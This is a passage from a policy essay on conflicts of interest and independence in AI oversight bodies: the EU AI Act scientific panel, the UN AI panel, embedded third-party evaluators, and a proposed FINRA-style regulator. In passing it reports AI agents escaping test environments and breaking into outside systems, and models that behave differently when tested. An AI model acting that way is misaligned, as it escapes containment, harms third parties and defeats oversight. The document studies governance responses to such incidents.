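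In October 2026 the British government answered a question in the House of Lords about the LawZero grant. It said the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff costs and overheads, and that the advisory board had no role in choosing which projects to fund. It did not answer the part of the question about board members' declarations of interests and recusals. Asked separately about the Mila contract, a minister confirmed that officials had assessed conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but did not release the assessment or a summary.

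Overlapping roles are not evidence of misconduct. Kahl describes his points as questions for the institutions, "not allegations against the scientist". The grant went to LawZero, not to Bengio. Kahl also gives a practical reason for the other contract: Mila could hire staff to research and draft the report under Bengio's direction. But advisers kept out of grant decisions can still influence a programme's priorities before anyone applies. The first call for applications came out on the day the government announced the board, so the extent of that influence depends on whether officials had consulted its members beforehand.

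Even if conflicts of interest are perfectly managed, an expert who advises several bodies can make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. A minister who gets the same warning from the International AI Safety Report, the EU panel and the UN panel may think three separate groups reached the same conclusion, even if one expert helped shape all three. The effect is probably small when that expert has one vote among 60, but it may be larger when he chairs the group or chooses its writers. Each body could reduce the problem by asking prospective members about their other advisory posts and giving the lead on a disputed question to someone who has not already worked on it elsewhere.

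### Sixty experts for the European AI Office

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to appoint a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel warns the AI Office about systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. It also advises on which models belong in this group and how to test them. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 members in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Two months later, the AI Office gained the power to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

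Most of the experts work in academia, and the others work in public-sector organisations, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission. Ten belong to the European research network ELLIS. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members work at a Cambridge centre for the study of intelligence, and two more used to work there, according to the University of Cambridge. A rule about company contracts would not reveal that five of the 60 members have worked at the same research centre.

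The panel also has members with experience outside universities. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. The AI Office can therefore consult people who have worked at frontier companies, even though current company employees cannot join the panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the test of independence. During a two-year term, an expert may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if this could affect their independence. "Provider" is a broad term, so the rule covers many more companies than the few that build frontier models. Experts must also declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including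 relevant facts about close relatives. They must update these declarations when their circumstances change, and the Commission publishes them.

Several ties could still escape the ban on jobs and contracts:

- **Past employment.** The ban covers the term of office, so a former employee may join. Any hope of returning to the company is hard to detect.
- **Shares.** An expert may have no contract with a company but still own part of it. She must declare the shares, and the Commission then has to decide whether she can work on a particular task.
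- **An employer's contracts.** A company may pay a professor's university or an evaluator that employs a panel member. The expert is not personally a party to the contract, although a large payment could affect his or her job.

Strict and lenient versions of this test both had supporters before the appointments. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from an Irish civil liberties group, warned that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly, and asked the Commission to avoid all conflicts. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, argued in Tech Policy Press in October 2025 that the best people in AI often have industry-linked research grants, testing contracts or policy work. He thought this need not be a problem if the panel also had a decent number of members without such ties. The final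 rule is closer to ICCL's position on current company staff and to Zenner's on everyone else.

Nationality also limits the choice. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no such country may have more than three. That leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, and the Commission has filled 11 of them. The rule gives small countries representation, but the leading frontier companies are American, so many of the people who have worked at one compete for those few places.

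### A separate forum for industry

European companies and their critics can also advise through the Advisory Forum, a much larger body whose 174 members the European Commission chose from more than 700 applications. The Commission says the members come from industry, academia and civil society, and they advise on subjects such as technical standards and the difficulties of complying with the Act. Several EU agencies and standards organisations have permanent seats.

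Company representatives on the Forum do not have to claim to be independent. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the members elected one co-chair from the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata to represent commercial views, and another from a digital rights group to represent non-commercial views. Officials who receive advice from the Starkdata executive know whose interests she represents, and they can ask the scientific panel whether her technical claims are correct.

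Openness does not make the Forum balanced, though. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, or about 21%, and objects that public-interest groups have too few seats. The count is only a rough guide to public-interest representation, because a trade association can also register as a non-profit, and a university professor may share a rights group's concerns without belonging to one. Even with one seat each, a large company can pay somebody to attend every meeting and comment on every document, while a small charity may not be able to.

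### How the panel raises an alarm

The scientific panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or is powerful enough to fall under the rules on systemic risk. The panel can issue one without a request from the AI Office. It can also seek information from a company, but only through the AI Office.

| Step | Support needed among 60 members | What the AI Office does |
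|---|---|---|
| Request for company information | The member leading the task, with authorisation from at least 20 members | Decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
| Qualified alert | At least 31 members | Decides within two weeks whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures from the company |

The two weeks begin only when the AI Office has a complete file, and the office may ask for more information before it decides. Most of the delay may come earlier, while busy panel members read the evidence and vote. An alert needs a majority of all members, so not responding effectively counts as a vote against, unless the panel's rules of procedure treat silence as consent. If 20 members were unavailable, an alert would need support from 31 of the other 40, or 78%.

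Confidentiality makes the vote harder. When the AI Office obtains documents for the panel, it may show them only to the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two. An alert that relied on those documents would therefore need votes from at least 28 people who had not read them. Those members can still question their colleagues and look at public evidence, but they have to trust the three who read the confidential documents.

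The pay rules could discourage alerts too. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for work they begin themselves. A professor could spend several unpaid weeks investigating an AI model and find that it is safe. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, people search for evidence against the default only if someone rewards them enough to justify the effort. A modest fee for well-documented investigations, whether or not they led to an alert, would reward members for the search without giving them a financial reason to issue an alert.

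The panel also depends on the institution it advises. The Commission appoints the members and chooses who works on each task, in consultation with the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat. The panel's opinions are public unless publication would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel its reasons if it refuses to request company information, but not if it closes an alert without action. An AI Office under political pressure could therefore ignore an alert without having to explain itself publicly.

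### Forty people and the October meeting

The AI Office may need many more staff of its own. Its AI safety unit had about 40 people in September 2026, according to a New York Times article summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Even if all 40 are technical specialists, that is well below the British institute's technical headcount. The panel cannot make up the difference, since its 60 members would together do the work of about six full-time employees if each gave two days a month.

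The unit had a difficult case from the start. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so enforcement in this case is unclear, according to the newsletter. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament Zenner works for, said enforcement was not at the level he wanted.

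On 9 October the panel held a special meeting to discuss models that had escaped human control, the growing difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that help improve themselves. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports. The AI Office asked how often models had breached containment, whether the incidents had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices.

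This is the clearest sign that the panel has influenced enforcement, but it is hard to say how much. The Commission has not identified which questions came from the panel, and a competent official might have asked all of them anyway. In late November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, dangerous weapons and loss of control.

The answers will also need checking. In an open letter summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), several research and campaign groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies report about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The groups want stricter enforcement, but their point also applies to officials who don't. If OpenAI reports three breaches of containment, the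 AI Office needs someone who can search the logs for unreported ones.

The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can also demand technical access to the model. A professor on the panel could therefore test a frontier model under the Commission's legal authority. The Commission must check whether the appointment would compromise the expert's other work for the panel.

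### The UN's broader test of independence

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Euronews (2026). The United States opposed the panel, calling it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate". The panel assesses evidence for governments and does not review individual model releases, so it needs broad expertise and credibility more than fast access to models.

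António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described the panel as fully independent and said that members would serve in a personal capacity, which means setting their employers' interests aside. But his nominees included Joelle Barral, who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a research scientist at Microsoft, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. The EU's rule would exclude both while they held those jobs, because it bars members from working for any AI provider.

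The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's earlier *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government. Each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies would have their own advisory council. This would have let the panel draw on company knowledge while making it harder for company staff to steer its conclusions.

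The UN panel also has to be independent of governments. Ukraine feared that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that because governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, the founding resolution set out no process for deciding its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. That gives governments more control, but members know the rules before a dispute begins.

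Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the panel's first report in July for leaving the panel's independence unclear. The report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund derived from technology wealth. It did not state how much each gave or on what conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these gaps are not evidence of capture. They also point out that the panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Publishing declarations would not solve the problem of relying on such evidence, because a company's selective evidence can still mislead an adviser with no conflicts.

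*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation published in September by the British newspaper Byline Times, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, AI companies the panel assessed. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties can be indirect, such as a grant from an AI investor's charity.

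Kahl reports that the UN assessed candidates' conflict-of-interest declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary. An acknowledged conflict may therefore be one that the UN already knew about and had dealt with, but outsiders cannot check this without published declarations and recusals. Tucker and colleagues describe several alternatives, including the European Medicines Agency's searchable public database of members' forms and the climate panel's standing committee, which reviews confidential disclosures. A combination of the two might suit the UN, because the experiments on disclosure suggest that announcing a conflict can leave bias in place.

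The panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment were present together in a real system. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model.

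That is partly a dispute about emphasis, since the panel also concluded that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards had fallen behind. But emphasis affects what regulators do next, because an official who sees mainly a misaligned model may pay for alignment research, while one who sees mainly negligence may fine the company. Tucker and colleagues had already suggested in July that the panel's priorities mirrored the research interests of its most prominent members, though they did not question those members' integrity. Tucker's group has intellectual commitments too, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The group proposes that the panel publish its members' disagreements, which could show readers which conclusions depend on a particular school of thought.

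### Access, speed, independence and public trust

| | British institute | EU panel and AI Office | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Access when companies agree | Legal powers, but doubtful reach over testing before release | No access of its own |
| Power over companies | None | The AI Office can demand changes, impose fines or have a model withdrawn | None |
| Main protection against company influence | Civil service rules | No current job or contract with a provider, and public declarations | Service in a personal capacity, with declarations and recusal |
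| Clearest result | Faults that companies repaired | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | A public assessment of one incident |

The British institute has the best record on access. Its staff have tested models before release with safeguards removed, which an outside panel could not easily arrange. But this access depends on companies' goodwill, while the AI Office can use the law against a company that refuses to cooperate. An institute like Britain's with the AI Office's legal powers would be stronger than either existing design.

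Permanent staff are also faster because they already have computers, test software and security arrangements. They can start when a model arrives, although the company decides how long they have. The UN panel published its brief about ten weeks after the July break-in, and the EU panel held its special meeting almost three weeks after that. Ten weeks is quick for a scientific assessment but far too slow for a release decision. A panel is better suited to questions that will matter for several models, such as which tests companies should run.

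The EU panel has the clearest rule against company influence, and journalists and rival experts can check its published declarations for problems. It is less independent of the AI Office than of companies. British testers have even less protection from ministers, but they depend less on documents chosen by a company because they can run the tests themselves. A former employee who can produce her own evidence may be more useful than an adviser who has no conflicts but sees only the company's evidence.

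No survey has compared public trust in these bodies. Gallup's American respondents preferred independent experts to the government as testers, which suggests that people would initially trust an expert panel more than a government institute. The panel could lose that trust if people learned that some of its members worked for Google DeepMind or had undisclosed ties to AI investors. A government institute might earn more trust over time by publishing its findings and what companies did about them.

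No one has compared the quality of their work either. A government could do so by giving its own staff and a team of outside experts the same access to the same unreleased model and having them work separately. Suppose the staff found 12 faults, the outsiders found eight, and four appeared on both lists. The outsiders would have added four faults that the staff had missed. The overlap would also help to estimate how many faults both teams missed. The staff found half of the outsiders' eight faults, so they may have found about half of all the faults, which would put the total at about 24. The two teams together found 16, so about eight would remain.

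This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams used the same standard tests, they would find many of the same faults, and the estimate of how many remain would be too low. A government would therefore learn most from outsiders whose methods differ from its own staff's.

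## Evaluators paid by industry and the proposed industry-funded regulator

A government that wanted a second team to search an unreleased model for faults would probably first approach a third-party evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, rather than a university. Evaluators are a third source of expertise, alongside academics and industry technologists, and they have usually seen more of the newest models than academics have. But a developer normally decides which evaluator to admit, what it may see and how much it may publish.

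### Money and access

Most evaluators are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, and nobody has settled who should pay for their work. The evaluator METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments from donors in six months. That is nearly five times what the American testing centre has for all of 2026, although donors may spread the money over several years.

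Donations can free an evaluator from company fees, but the developer still controls access to unreleased models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, gives an example of what a cooperative developer can offer. Anthropic gave the reviewers five passages it had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers try to mark every conclusion that depends on non-public evidence, so readers at least know which ones they can't check.

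### Two incidents in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research investigate. METR's August report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Without the report, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what happened inside the company.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators first had two days on site, then returned twice, for six days in all, or at most 18 working days between them. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had far worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A regulator can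 therefore rely more on the report's outline of events than on its finer judgements about what the agents were trying to do. It could also set a minimum length for such investigations, so that the company under investigation doesn't decide when they end.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the second incident, in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from cybersecurity test environments that should have been sealed, and then got into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed the incident, and the misconfigured tests were linked to Irregular, an outside security company. Sealing a test environment takes engineering skill and a check of the setup before the test begins, even when the evaluator is independent of the developer. A regulator that approves evaluators should therefore examine how they run their tests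 as well as who pays them. METR is now investigating this incident too, which is useful but suggests that few organisations can do such work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone leaves out, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo sells services in this field, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the first two points are hard to dispute after July.

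In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work within the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". By mid-October Anthropic had started giving a team from METR that access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

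Accenture is hard to classify under this test. Anthropic will pay for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but it presumably earns more when Anthropic's products sell. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it. That rule would exclude Accenture but not METR.

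Publication has been harder to agree on than access. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knows control what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserves the right to approve reports. New evaluators, which would include most university teams, therefore have the least control over what they publish.

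OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls | OpenAI may withhold information and approves the staff it interviews |
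| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | The first assessment covers that run only |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience |

These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who approaches it and whom OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind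 of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Some employees may prefer to keep quiet anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety staff for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Both explanations could be true, since a company's confidentiality rules also govern what its staff may tell an evaluator. An employee who knows about a hidden fault now has to guess whether she would be fired for reporting it to an evaluator.

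Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. The work will start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve each team member and can ask for redactions. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. In return, it may report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for its team of six, who will spend four months at the company.

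The right to report refusals is valuable to a regulator. An official who knows that OpenAI withheld records can treat the gap as a warning, or demand the records if she has the legal power, but she still won't know what they contain. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a law could require that the regulator also receive them in confidence.

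Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. He also suspects that Goodfire's assignment is closer to contract work than to independent assessment. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is true, a rule that covers only fees and shares would miss an important conflict of interest, because an assessor may hope that the company it assesses will make another offer.

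### A voluntary accord and state licences

Both companies' plans also help them keep a promise to the president. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, six technology companies agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already described its four assessments as supporting its commitments under the Accord. A signatory can therefore choose the auditor, negotiate the limits of the assessment and present the result as compliance, and no official can refuse it.

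States have gone further. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam). Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote on 2 December 2026, in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, that California would soon start to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. A register of approved auditors would let a state reject those who are incompetent or have obvious conflicts of interest. It would do less to stop the remaining auditors from competing on leniency if developers can still choose among them.

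The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", which is behind many of these laws. Under her model, the government sets a required level of safety and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Private regulators could update their tests faster than an agency can write rules, and competition should reward better methods. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers. Their certificates would help a developer in court but not shield it entirely. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal officials.

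In most of these schemes the developer selects and pays its verifier, which AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls a key design flaw. The Gujarat trial supports this criticism, since auditors reported far more honestly when factories neither chose nor paid them. A state could keep the licences but assign verifiers itself and pay them from a common fund. Anthropic seems to have preferred the usual arrangement. A draft bill it privately shared with lawmakers would have let companies pay their evaluators and would have overridden state laws on evaluation, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

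AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, which gives it a reason to hire good testers and listen to them. It would also have to keep its prices low enough to win customers, but underpricing policies would eventually hurt it.

This works well for accidents that an insurer can afford, but much less well for the largest ones. To use invented figures, suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year for society but only $1 million for the insurer. A $5 million test that halved the chance would save society $50 million a year and the insurer $500,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it. Insurers also have few past claims to help them price very rare disasters.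 Insurance could add a useful group of testers, but a regulator would still have to set requirements for catastrophic risks.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American stockbroking firms under the SEC's supervision, and membership is practically compulsory for them. Congress has set up similar bodies for the electricity grid and horse racing.

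Thomas proposed a version for AI in April 2026. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, and days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop one for the government. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the head of Microsoft supported the idea and that Altman, Elon Musk and David Sacks spoke warmly of it. Sacks had generally opposed technology regulation, but he thought this was better than direct regulation by the government. The details of the regulator's board and budget are more important because many of the companies it would regulate like the plan, though their support doesn't make it a bad one.

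Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers submit models to the regulator up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The regulator would initially design its tests with the companies, then develop secret tests of its own so that developers could not train their models to pass. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy responded to Hassabis in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

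| Proposal | Who governs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry |
| Thomas | A board on which independent governors outnumber industry's by two or three | A levy on companies that provide computing power |
| Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy | Separate arrangements for safety specifications, testing tools and evaluations | Only non-industry money for specifications; industry money for shared tools |

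Hassabis would put leading technical experts on the regulator's board. Thomas disagrees because governors approve rules and settle disputes but don't write the rules or run the tests. He thinks governors need to understand AI, but above all they need judgement, political skill and experience of overseeing people who resist oversight. In his view, they should resemble an activist investor more than an eminent academic. Full-time technical staff would draft the rules, and member companies would second engineers to the technical committees to keep the rules up to date.

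Thomas is probably right to leave specialists off the board. A governor who has to decide whether a company concealed a test result needs to know how to question its executives, and can ask staff about the statistics. His plan for the committees that write the tests is weaker. If company secondees are the only outsiders on them, the secondees' assumptions will shape each rule before an independent governor sees it, and a board without specialists may not notice what the draft omits. An academic or an independent evaluator could do more good on one of those committees than on the board. Thomas doesn't provide for this, but his design allows it.

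### Counting votes on the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. According to Thomas, a public governor must have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. Under a similar rule for AI, an engineer who left a frontier company last year would count as industry, whereas the EU's panel could accept her as independent. FINRA's test, like the EU's, could miss a company's payments to a professor's university, so an AI version should mention research funding.

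The public governors' majority of two is fairly thin. If all 22 governors vote and industry's ten vote together, industry needs only two public governors to win. If each public governor independently has a 10% chance of siding with industry on a disputed rule, industry wins 34% of the time. If that chance rises to 20%, industry wins 73% of the time, even though public governors still hold most of the seats. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this kind of change "composition drift", in which new conflicts among public representatives slowly move a board away from public priorities.

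Industry may not vote as a bloc, though. Thomas expects developers to want strict checks on their rivals, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. This rivalry should help when a case concerns one company, but much less when every developer would like shorter tests. He also wants the members as a group to elect the industry governors, so that no single company controls a seat.

Under his method for choosing independent governors, a new candidate would need majority support from both the independent and the industry governors. This should produce governors whom companies respect, but on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block a critic by withholding their votes. A safer rule would let industry comment on candidates but reject them only for a stated conflict of interest or lack of competence.

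Thomas wants governors to serve terms of more than four years, so that a new president cannot quickly replace the board. But longer terms also give a governor who was independent when she joined more time to acquire a consulting contract or a company grant. Requiring governors to declare their industry ties every year, and removing those with a disqualifying tie, would reduce this risk without letting politicians dismiss governors for their opinions.

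### Who pays, and for what

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare evaluators funded by developers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities the banks had issued, which undermined public trust. The comparison fits the licensed verifiers best, since a developer could switch from a strict one to a lenient one. A single compulsory regulator would remove that choice, though companies could still try to influence it through its budget or board.

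Thomas's levy on computing power would weaken the influence of any one developer. Providers would pass the cost on to their customers, and the law would set upper and lower limits on the rate. Even a 0.1% levy on the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026 would raise $50 million, more than three times the American testing centre's budget for the year. But the money would still come from industry, and Google would pay the levy as a provider while also having a vote as a developer.

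That is why Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy don't want money generated by AI companies to influence the definition of "safe". Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, since that funding matters less if somebody else decides what counts as a pass. The rule would be difficult to apply to charitable funding, because several major donors to AI safety have held stakes in AI companies. Public money is the obvious alternative, but Congress has so far provided little, and a president could use the budget to apply pressure.

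Critics also fault FINRA's own record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it, and its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett thinks its fines are too low, according to Kahn. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may not be neutral, but its count relied on public records.

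Supporters could reply that FINRA would be worse without SEC oversight, which argues for a strong supervisor. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation under such a supervisor. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built over nearly a century. No comparable body of federal law exists for AI, so a new organisation would have to write most of the rules it enforced.

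### Constitutional limits

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give a private body. Private experts may help write and apply rules if public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers an order keeping an AI model off the market directly comparable, because billions of dollars may depend on it.

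Closer government control would partly defeat the purpose of the plan, because it makes a private regulator more secure in court but also slower and more political. According to the Cato Institute, this happened in finance. In the 1930s the SEC meant to let exchanges largely govern themselves and to intervene only as a last resort, but Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. The same process would weaken one of Thomas's main arguments for a private board, which is that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies but could not dismiss the board's governors. The president would still control the supervising agency, which could veto candidates for the board, reject its rules and write rules itself if the board failed to act.

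The Cato Institute would therefore split the work among smaller private bodies, each overseen by an agency that knows the subject. A body for hacking might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Federal officials would keep the power to impose penalties or stop a release. The plan suits university specialists, who could advise on the danger they know. But it would spread a small supply of AI testers over several bodies, none of which would be clearly responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises the law professor Kevin Frazier's argument that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting such risks or judging companies' remedies.

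Under any of these designs, a public official has to be able to overrule the private experts, so the supervising agency needs its own technical staff. Bessent's plan reportedly gives supervision to the SEC, which Thomas thinks lacks the expertise and security clearances to assess whether models pose hacking or biological threats. Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the existing testing centre.

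### The plan in December 2026

The White House chief of staff was reviewing Bessent's proposal in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described it as an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In September Trump chose the voluntary Accord. By late November, according to Tam, Congress had passed none of the bills that would require independent audits. In early December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas in circulation, though they would prefer a new public agency.

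Thomas believes a full version needs an act of Congress, but the president could begin without one. Under the Defense Production Act, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers to write testing guidelines, then favour companies that follow them in government AI purchases. Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a clear timetable for making the system compulsory, with independent audits. Until then, a developer that expected a bad result could decline to submit its model.
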